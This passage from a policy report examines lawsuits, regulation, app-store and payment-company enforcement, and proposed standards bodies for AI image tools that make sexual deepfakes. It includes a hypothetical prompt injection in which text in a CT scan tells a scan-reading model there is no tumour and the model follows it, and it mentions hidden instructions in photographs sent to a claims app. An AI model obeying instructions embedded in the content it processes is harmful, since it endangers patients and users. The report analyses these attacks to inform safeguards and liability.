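The Dutch order is stricter than the EU's later ban, which allows a system with reasonable and adequate safeguards. The order forbids the deepfakes themselves, although xAI had argued that nobody can guarantee full compliance. It was also easier to obtain, because Offlimits did not have to prove a failure rate. Golunova (2026) explains in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that justified doubt about the safeguards was enough to make the case urgent.

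The Dutch court ruled 35 days after the request. The European Commission's case was still undecided after ten months, as Vergnolle notes, but it covers X's whole risk-management system and could end in a much larger fine. It is less clear whether the Dutch order changed Grok, because there is no evidence that the deepfakes Wired found on Grok's website in June depicted anyone living in the Netherlands.

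### Private suits in the United States and Britain

| Claimant | Main complaint | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, mother of one of Musk's children | Grok made sexual images of her, including as a child | A New York judge ordered the case moved to Texas |
| Four people suing under pseudonyms in San José | xAI released Grok without adequate safeguards | The case continues in California |
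| Teenagers from Tennessee | An app using xAI's technology made abuse images of them | Pending in California |
| Jess Asato, a British member of parliament | Grok's design breached her privacy and data rights | xAI filed its defence on 29 October |

None of these suits has led to a known ruling on whether xAI is liable for Grok's pictures. Virginia and Oregon also sued in November under consumer protection laws, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

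The main legal question in the United States is how far Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act applies. This 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects X from most private claims when a user uploads a fake made elsewhere. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the Tennessee case to test where that protection ends.

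An AI company can argue that the user provided the photograph and the instruction. The claimants can reply that the photograph showed a dressed person and that Grok generated the rest. This reply fits the law's wording better, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. Asato alleges that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details. If an American claimant proved the same, it would be hard to describe Grok as a neutral tool.

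A procedural ruling has made Section 230 less useful to defendants. In *CA v. Meta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 protection. If the San José judge denies xAI that protection, the company will normally have to hand over evidence and perhaps face a trial before it can appeal, which gives it a stronger reason to settle.

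So far the parties have argued mostly about where to hold the trial. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas. xAI argues that three of the San José plaintiffs accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The fourth is not alleged to use X. Her father faces charges related to child abuse material, and she says he used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor.

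Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the San José judge refused in late September to move or pause the case. In New York, by contrast, the judge in St. Clair's case refused to delay its transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI has also sued St. Clair in Texas for bringing her case in New York, by which point a victim with less money might have given up.

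Victims who sue also risk being publicly identified. xAI tried to make the San José plaintiffs reveal their names, but the judge let them stay anonymous, finding their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

The Tennessee case matters most for companies that supply models to others. According to Fortune (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the person who distributed the images used an app that had licensed xAI's technology and served as a "cut-out or middleman". xAI could argue that the app's developer was responsible for its filters. If the court rejects that argument, a model supplier could owe damages to someone who has no contract with either company. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), now represents five children and alleges that Grok made about 7,000 explicit images from a photograph of one 11-year-old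 girl.

Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports a different defence in Asato's case. xAI, now called SpaceXSI, says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of her "being chloroformed". It argues that the remaining pictures cannot invade her privacy because reasonable viewers would recognise them as fictitious. It also says it did not determine what users asked for.

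The argument about realism is weaker against her data protection claim, because false information about an identifiable person can still be personal data. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she wants money as well as a court order requiring xAI to delete every copy and take "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from generating images of her. A company could block one person's name and face, but such an order would protect only people who can afford to sue.

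### How the EU's new product liability rules work

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 gives injured people another route to compensation. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must put it into national law. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose that in January 2027 a software company starts selling a program that reads CT scans using a model rented from an AI company. A patient's scan contains a line of text saying there is no tumour. The program follows the text, and the patient gets treatment six months late.

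The patient's claim must first involve a product. The directive counts software as a product, including software that a customer uses through the cloud, so its scope is broader than that of the Cyber Resilience Act. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the result.

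Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. A program that reads scans and treats stray text in them as instructions would probably fail this test, although the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

The patient must then show damage that the directive covers, which means death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to private property or the loss of private data. A purely financial loss does not count, nor does a breach of privacy by itself. Only individuals can claim, so the motor insurer could not use the directive to recover money that its claims app paid to a fraudster.

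The defect must also have caused the damage. Here the patient has to show that earlier treatment would have led to a better outcome, which can be the hardest part of a medical case. A court can presume the causal link if the injury is typical of the defect. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if a doctor also missed the tumour.

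The directive's disclosure rules may be its most important contribution to security. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A patient could therefore obtain the attack success rates that the AI Act does not entitle an integrator to see. But the software company may not have those records, so the patient might need to sue the AI company as well.

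Under the directive, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and made the finished product defective, and the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The AI company has a defence if the fault lay in the product's design or in the software company's instructions. It might argue, for example, that the program should have removed text from scans before sending them to the model. The two companies can divide the cost between themselves by contract, but a liability limit in that contract does not reduce what they owe the patient.

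| | Scan reader misses a tumour | Claims app leaks a customer's file | Photo editor makes an intimate fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | Probably | Probably | Disputed, because the user intended the abuse |
| Does the damage count? | Yes, if the delay caused injury | Only if the leak led to a recognised mental illness or other listed damage | Only if the fake led to a recognised mental illness or other listed damage |
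| Who might have to pay? | Software company, AI company or both | Maker of the app, AI company or both | Provider of the editor, perhaps its model supplier |

If an image editor broke the AI Act's ban, the victim of an intimate fake can also argue that the editor lacked the safety that the law requires. No court has yet decided whether the ban counts as a product safety rule for this purpose. The directive will probably change medical software sooner than image generators, because physical injury fits its categories more easily.

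### What app stores, hosts and advertising platforms have done

App stores can act against an app without proving damage, because developers accept the store's rules when they submit it. Google Play prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer calls them pranks, and Apple prohibits overtly sexual material. Both companies review apps before listing them, so they could also test whether a photo editor will undress a clothed woman in a picture.

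Apple's and Google's app reviews have missed many apps that can undress women in pictures or put their faces on naked bodies. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Apple said it had removed 28 of the 47, and Google said it had suspended several. Two of the apps that Apple removed soon returned after their developers submitted changed versions.

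The group cited estimates that the apps it found had 705 million lifetime downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue. Many were general image or face-swap apps, so an unknown share of this money came from ordinary uses. Apple and Google usually take 15 to 30 per cent of payments made through their stores, so their combined share would have been between $18 million and $35 million if all the revenue had passed through them. Those sums are tiny for either company, which suggests that weak checking explains the apps' presence better than a need for the income does.

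The stores were more cautious with a large company. On 9 January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had dealt with the sexualised images, but both apps stayed in the stores. The stores had some reason to hesitate over X, because removing it would have taken a news source away from millions of people who had never used Grok to edit a picture, but that reason was much weaker for the separate Grok app.

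Websites do not need an app store, but they depend on other services. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that Mantzarlis co-founded, examined 85 nudification sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. These companies often supply services automatically, without examining the customer, but they can withdraw them once someone reports a site.

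How much cutting off a service achieves depends on the kind of service. The forum Mr. Deepfakes, which had years of stored material, closed in May 2025 after an important supplier withdrew and the site lost data. A nudification tool may need only a model, a payment page and a new address to start again. When Wired asked the messaging service Telegram in 2024 about at least 50 bots that made nudified images, the bots disappeared, but some of their creators said they would make another the next day.

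Advertising platforms have also had trouble keeping out nudification services. Mantzarlis counted more than 8,000 advertisements for one such service, CrushAI, on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. He estimated that about 90 per cent of the service's traffic came from Facebook and Instagram, which shows how much a tool can depend on one company's platforms. Meta removed individual advertisements and blocked web addresses, but the advertiser returned with new ones. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind the service in Hong Kong.

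### How payment companies affect the business

Indicator estimated that 18 of the sites together earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The often-quoted figure of $36 million a year comes from doubling the upper estimate. Doubling the lower one gives about $5 million. The 85 sites had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, most of whom presumably paid nothing.

Card companies can force a site to change quickly. On 4 December 2020, *The New York Times* published a column about child abuse videos on the pornography site Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there six days later. By 14 December, the site had removed millions of videos uploaded by users whose identity it had not verified.

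Mastercard followed this with a general rule. Since October 2021, banks that connect adult sites to its network have had to confirm that those sites verify the age and identity of everyone depicted, review material before publication, and resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual content within seven business days. The rule protects the people depicted, which most other contracts do not. A nudification tool whose users upload pictures of strangers could not pass the identity check.

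Sellers of such tools therefore try to keep them from looking like adult sites. They can send customers to a payment page that appears to sell something else, or ask for cryptocurrency. In August 2025, 47 US attorneys general urged payment companies to do more to find these sellers and cut them off.

Losing card payments does not necessarily close a site. A site that earns $100,000 a month, 80 per cent of it by card, would still earn $40,000 a month if it lost its card processor and a quarter of its card customers switched to cryptocurrency. That may easily cover its computing costs. The 60 per cent loss of revenue would hurt the owner much more than it would protect the people in the pictures.

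The effect is stronger on companies that want to stay in legitimate business. Payment companies got Civitai to ban models of real people, which years of criticism had not achieved. But its card processor stopped serving it in the same month because the site still allowed other explicit AI material. Companies have less reason to meet one demand if they lose the service over another.

### What the payment card standard has that image models lack

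Card companies have gone further in protecting their customers' card numbers. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) dates from 2004, and a council founded by five card companies now maintains it. It is a private standard, but shops must follow it to accept cards. The requirement reaches them through the card networks' contracts with banks and the banks' contracts with shops. A bank can charge a shop that breaks the rules or stop processing its payments.

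The standard combines general duties with fixed tests. Companies with systems exposed to the internet normally need a scan by an approved outside firm every three months. A system generally fails if the scan finds a flaw rated 4.0 or higher on a common ten-point severity scale. The largest merchants also need a yearly assessment, while many smaller ones can assess themselves.

PCI DSS also requires a shop to have written agreements with the companies that handle card data for it and to check their compliance at least once a year. Those companies must tell the shop, when asked, whether they comply and which requirements they cover. If the motor insurer had the same right to information from its AI company, it could find out how the model handles instructions hidden in photographs without relying on the company's goodwill.

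| | Payment cards | Image-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Who can cut a company off | Card networks, through banks | Stores, hosts and payment companies, each under its own rules |
| Common test | Regular scans with a pass mark | None for image attacks |
| Supplier's duty to inform customers | Part of the standard | Depends mainly on the contract |
| Who loses money after a failure | Often banks and merchants | Often nobody in the supply chain |

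The last row explains much of the difference. Stolen card numbers cost banks money, so the card networks had a reason to pay for a standard and enforce it. App stores could also require photo-editing apps to pass a common test before they are listed and again whenever their model changes, but the stores would have to pay for testing that mainly benefits people who are not the stores' customers.

Even the card standard does not guarantee security. An assessor certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers before the end of that year. A certificate describes a company's systems on the day of the assessment, so one for an image model could go out of date sooner, because image models can change more often than shop tills.

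### Security clauses from buyers and insurers

A public buyer can put a security standard in a contract even where the law requires none. In 2025 a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated its voluntary model clauses for buying AI. One version follows the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including robustness and cybersecurity, and a lighter version is for other systems. A hospital could add a maximum attack success rate for scans that contain misleading text, but it would have to write the test itself.

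Buyers do not always use this power. In September 2025 the US General Services Administration agreed to make Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents each. In January 2026, while governments elsewhere were investigating or blocking Grok, the US defence secretary announced that his department would use it too. Defence staff may use the model for quite different work, but the purchase still reduced the commercial pressure on xAI just after its safeguards had failed in public.

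Liability insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One excludes injury, property damage and harm from published material. Another excludes only harm from published material, which includes some invasions of privacy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for several kinds of business policy.

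An insurance exclusion removes coverage from careful and careless companies alike, so it does not set a security standard. It may discourage a company from releasing a risky product, but if the company releases it anyway and cannot pay damages itself, victims can recover less money.

Insurers can enforce security standards more effectively by making them a condition of cover. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began to ask whether customers used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had answered this question falsely. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. Companies could previously ignore official advice about login security, but a wrong answer on an insurance form could now leave them without cover.

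Some insurers are trying similar conditions for AI. Since 2025 the Canadian company Armilla has offered cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that can pay out when a model performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own standard. These products give insurers a reason to measure failures. But underwriters need records of past losses to set a fair price, and few exist for prompt injection through images. People harmed by intimate fakes seldom recover anything from the provider, so its insurer may have little loss to prevent.

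### Days without a hearing

Critics of private enforcement object that a few companies can destroy a business without a hearing. In July 2025 the game shop itch.io hid its adult games and books from search after a campaign group complained to payment companies. It gave creators no warning, and it hid lawful work along with the material the group had complained about. Mastercard denied requiring restrictions on games, but Steam, a larger game shop, said payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's reputation. These conflicting accounts made it hard for creators to tell whose decision to challenge.

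The card security standard has produced similar disputes. After hackers attacked the American retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from the retailer's banks. The banks passed the cost on to Genesco, which had to pay first and sue Visa afterwards. The developer of a small photo editor probably could not afford such a lawsuit.

Supporters reply that a picture can spread widely in a day, so a slow remedy may do little for the person in it. Visa and Mastercard acted against Pornhub in six days, and Apple removed apps soon after the Tech Transparency Project reported them. The argument for speed is strong for a tool that advertises undressing people, because blocking it while someone checks the facts harms few lawful users. It is weaker for a general photo editor or a site that hosts thousands of artists.

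The Dutch case suggests that a court can act faster than a regulator, which took a year, though more slowly than a card company, which took six days. The Amsterdam court heard both sides, gave reasons and imposed a penalty within five weeks. But the case needed a foundation with lawyers and its own test results, and the three companies involved had public addresses. A court order is much less useful against an anonymous owner who can open a new site overnight, and a payment company or host has the advantage there.

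The EU's Digital Services Act provides some protection against arbitrary removals by requiring app stores to give reasons when they remove an app and to offer an internal complaint procedure. Someone who reported an app can also complain if the store decides to keep it. These rights do not apply to card networks, so a developer who loses card payments, or a woman who wants a nudification site to lose them, must rely on whatever procedure the network chooses to offer.

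## Competing proposals for who should set the standards

If "adequate safeguards" is to mean the same thing for every provider, someone has to decide how often a lawful photo editor's safeguards may fail. A card company can cut off a nudification site within days, and a court can ban one kind of picture within weeks, but neither is well placed to set that failure rate. Politicians, AI companies and academics have proposed six main candidates: a public regulator, an industry-funded body, state-licensed private evaluators, European standards committees, the courts, and an international framework.

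### One decision to test them on

A hypothetical AI photo editor receives 10 million lawful requests a month and 50,000 hostile requests to undress a real person. Its provider can choose one of three filter settings.

| Filter | Hostile requests that succeed | Abusive pictures a month | Lawful requests blocked a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 0.5% | 250 | 50,000 |
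| Strict | 0.1% | 50 | 200,000 |

Moving the limit from loose to medium prevents 750 abusive pictures and blocks 40,000 more lawful requests, or about 53 for each picture prevented. Moving it from medium to strict prevents another 200 pictures and blocks another 150,000 lawful requests, or 750 for each picture prevented. Setting the limit means deciding whether preventing one abusive picture justifies blocking 750 lawful requests.

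Whoever sets the limit should understand the tests, be independent of the companies that pay for stricter filters, and be able to act quickly when attacks change. The limit should apply to products built on another company's model or on an open-weight model. Someone must have the power to enforce it, and the people in the pictures should have a say.

### A public regulator that can refuse a release

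*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, discussed licences as one way to make a company show that a model is safe enough before release. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and that a developer may be unable to contain them once a model has spread. The paper focused on the most capable models, but its argument also applies to open-weight image generators, which developers cannot recall once released.

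Several American politicians now want federal powers of this kind. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

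*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) has a more detailed plan that borrows from the regulation of nuclear sites and laboratories. Government agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, as they do in large banks.

Of the six candidates, a regulator has the most direct power to make providers comply. It could publish a draft of the photo editor's limit, hear from victims, artists and providers, and then keep any editor that exceeded the final limit off the market. Courts could review the regulator's reasons.

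Licensing every image model in advance would be impractical. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 2.9 million models of all kinds. Spending one day on each of 1 per cent of them would keep about 130 people busy for a year, while the European Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A regulator could instead set a limit for all image editors and test a selection of those on sale, but it would find some failures only after people had been harmed.

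The Senate draft carries another risk for people depicted in fakes, because it would override state AI laws, which could include Minnesota's ban.

### An industry-funded body on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, outlined a different plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

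The AI body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. Its developer would voluntarily submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attacks and biology. Once the review had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the US market.

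Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the companies when developing the tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

Hassabis's proposal is weakest at the step from voluntary to mandatory review. He does not specify who would decide that the review had worked well enough to become mandatory, and a private body cannot keep a model off the market unless the law gives it that power. Companies could cooperate for years without the review ever becoming binding.

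Events since July have made this concern more serious. The White House considered a plan based on FINRA, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers. The body would resemble FINRA, except that no federal agency would supervise it.

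The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though models that reached the capability threshold could come under the standards later.

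The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three policy specialists, including two former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST, examines the FINRA model. It compares industry funding to the credit-rating business, in which companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that an evaluator without guaranteed access can examine only what a company chooses to show it.

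They propose separating three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Running the evaluations would be a third, separate job. For the photo editor, people with no financial stake would choose between the medium and strict settings, while companies would help build the test. This is better than giving all three jobs to a single industry body, whose members would lose business whenever a filter blocked a lawful request.

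### Private evaluators that compete for customers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would check the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

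Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation lacks democratic legitimacy. Competition among private regulators would give them a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests. One regulator might specialise in image editors and retest them automatically whenever their models changed.

The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. If five evaluators would each wrongly pass an unsafe editor one time in ten, and their mistakes were independent, a provider that tried all five would have about a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9^5). A government could reduce this danger by requiring evaluators to report every failed attempt and by retesting some of the editors they pass.

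It would also need good data on outcomes. Such data is easier to collect for self-driving cars, whose crashes leave records, than for fake intimate images, whose victims often never learn of them. A regulator could therefore appear successful because few people complained.

Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would designate private organisations to certify AI developers that chose to take part. An early version would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but could have left injured people without compensation. The bill stalled in committee that year.

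In a regulatory market, the government would still have to make the hardest decision about the photo editor, which is where to set the limit. Private regulators would compete over how to meet and measure that limit.

### Europe's committees and the courts

European co-regulation also divides the work among legislators, standards committees and the Commission. Its advantage over a purely private body is that the Commission can refuse a weak standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. Its main weakness is that large companies influence the committees.

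Co-regulation currently sets no limit on the photo editor, because harmonised standards do not cover the ban on nudification. Legislators could extend co-regulation to the ban. A standards committee might then design a good test, but it would be poorly suited to choosing between the medium and strict settings, because the people depicted have no seat of their own on it.

Under a liability approach, courts decide after an injury whether the company took adequate care, and nobody sets a limit in advance. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, and making them pay for harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Weil would go beyond ordinary negligence and hold some developers liable however careful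 they had been.

American courts sometimes describe negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The strict filter prevents 200 more abusive pictures a month than the medium one but blocks 150,000 more lawful requests. If each blocked request costs its user one dollar, the burden is $150,000, and the strict filter is required if the harm from one abusive picture exceeds $750. Most courts would surely accept that it does. If the blocked requests included medical illustrations that raised the average cost to $100 per request, the harm would have to exceed $75,000. The formula makes the choice clearer, but judges still have to assign dollar values to both the abusive pictures prevented and the lawful requests blocked.

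A court gives the injured person a stronger voice than any other proposed standard-setter does, because she brings the case and can demand evidence. Courts are independent of AI companies, but they act slowly and only against a defendant someone can find. In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

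### A framework that crosses borders

A national limit is easier to avoid when an editor can operate from another country, so supporters of international rules want governments to agree on common requirements. Stan notes that on 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most capable AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It was signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The document has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

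Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN can include countries that no group of companies would invite, but it cannot make them agree or hold them to what they sign.

A single worldwide limit on what the photo editor may produce is unlikely, because countries disagree about which pictures are harmful. China bans pornography in general, while the EU permits fake bikini pictures that Minnesota's law may forbid. Countries could agree more easily on child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere. Governments could start there by adopting a shared test method and legally protecting the people who run the tests. Shared incident alerts would also help an insurer whose claims app has the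 same weakness as an app in another country.

### Lessons from older security regimes

None of these proposals has a long record in AI, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes seven American systems for enforcing security rules (one of its tables lists eight). These systems protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, and government information held by contractors and cloud companies.

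The researchers also reviewed earlier literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025. They spoke to few current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. They lacked the public data to establish which system produced the best security, so their findings are better evidence of how such systems fail than of which one to copy.

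They identify four things a system needs: a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Weakness in any of them tended to leave gaps.

The clearest lesson is that organisations' assessments of their own security can be unreliable. The US health department at first relied largely on health organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The defence department also let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found missing login protections and poorly protected information. It now requires independent assessments of many contractors.

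Voluntary rules had a similar problem in the electricity industry, where some companies did not fully follow the reliability standards the industry had written. Congress made those standards enforceable in 2005. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even industry-led systems depend on powers authorised by government. The electric grid supports this conclusion better than payment cards do, because card networks enforce their standard mainly through contracts.

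Public authorities had failures of their own. The number of investigators enforcing the health privacy law fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point only 60 were responsible for more than a million organisations. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. Officials had not updated the cyber security guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years.

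The researchers rate four possible arrangements for AI.

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for sales to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

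These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They concern the theft, misuse or compromise of powerful models, and the study did not examine harmful images.

Some of the lessons still apply to models that change every month. Independent checks are at least as important, because a company's description of last month's model may no longer be true. Requirements that specify a result, such as a maximum failure rate, also stay useful longer than instructions to use a particular filter. Yearly audits transfer badly, because with monthly updates they examine only one version in 12, and even quarterly tests miss two in three. An automated test before every update would suit image editors better, with human inspectors checking a sample of the results.

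Automation also has limits. Researchers found that some scanning tools for the payment card standard missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates they did not deserve. An automated system for judging pictures would likewise need regular checks against human judgement.

### Self-interest on one side, competence on the other

Critics of industry bodies argue that companies will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez accepts that AI needs limits but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with these laboratories, so he also has an interest in who sets the rules.

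Supporters can reply that the leading companies have the skills and computers that serious testing requires. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board and exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the threshold. FINRA's board must have more public than industry members. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them.

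This reply is persuasive for tests of whether a model can help design a biological weapon, but much less so for tests of image editors. Testing a photo editor thoroughly requires far less specialist knowledge than testing a model for biological risks, and two people were able to test the ten most popular nudification sites with one picture. The argument for letting companies lead is therefore weakest for the products in this report.

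The opposite objection is that governments are too slow and know too little. Evidence for this includes the outdated chemical guidance, the shortage of health investigators, and the increasing shift of testing expertise to private companies, which the Council on Foreign Relations article describes. A regulator that sets a poor test could also do harm, because providers would tune their filters to pass it.

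*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* answers that the United States already regulates nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and that doubters have lost faith in its ability to do hard things. Confidence alone would not provide the necessary staff, but the plan's proposal to draw on experts already working in national laboratories and several agencies is more convincing. Government testers have also found serious flaws, as CAISI did in ChatGPT Agent. China's numeric tests show that a state can set pass marks, although those marks may be poorly chosen.

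Both objections are weaker if one group designs the test and another chooses the limit. A regulator can set a limit on the number of victims without having to invent an attack on an image editor.

### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that many people trust neither companies nor governments with AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 62 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yet 58 per cent worried that regulation would not go far enough, and 21 per cent that it would go too far.

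Trust in AI regulation also depends on which government is regulating. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The low trust in the United States is a problem for any American body that hopes to write the world's standards, and it would be a larger one if AI companies funded that body.

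Public support is higher for independent experts. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that about seven in ten Americans wanted them to carry out safety tests. These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show whom people would trust to set a limit for fake intimate images. But they suggest that the public would accept outside testing more readily than a company's own assurance.

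### Which proposals would reach a small image generator

Most of these plans concern catastrophes, so they may not cover a firm with 12 employees that sells a photo editor built on an open-weight image model. Hassabis mentions watermarks for AI-generated images as a good practice, but his plan exempts models below the frontier. The proposed hazard levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Cantwell's framework also addresses "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360.

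The most demanding of RAND's arrangements would barely reach the firm either. It sorts general-purpose models by the computing used to train them and lets developers below 10^23 operations certify themselves, the method that failed for health records and defence contractors. The model card for the first public version of Stable Diffusion reports about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia's A100 chips. If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the total was:

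150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 operations = about 7 × 10^22 operations.

A model that later became a basis for many sexual fakes would therefore have fallen into the lowest tier. Computing power is a bad guide to whether a model can make fake nude images of real people, though it may be a reasonable guide to whether one can help with a cyber attack.

The table gives rough ratings of how well each of the six candidates would set the photo editor's limit, on the assumption that each works as its supporters intend.

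| | Technical knowledge | Independence from firms | Speed | Reach over third-party and open-weight models | Power to compel | Voice for people depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
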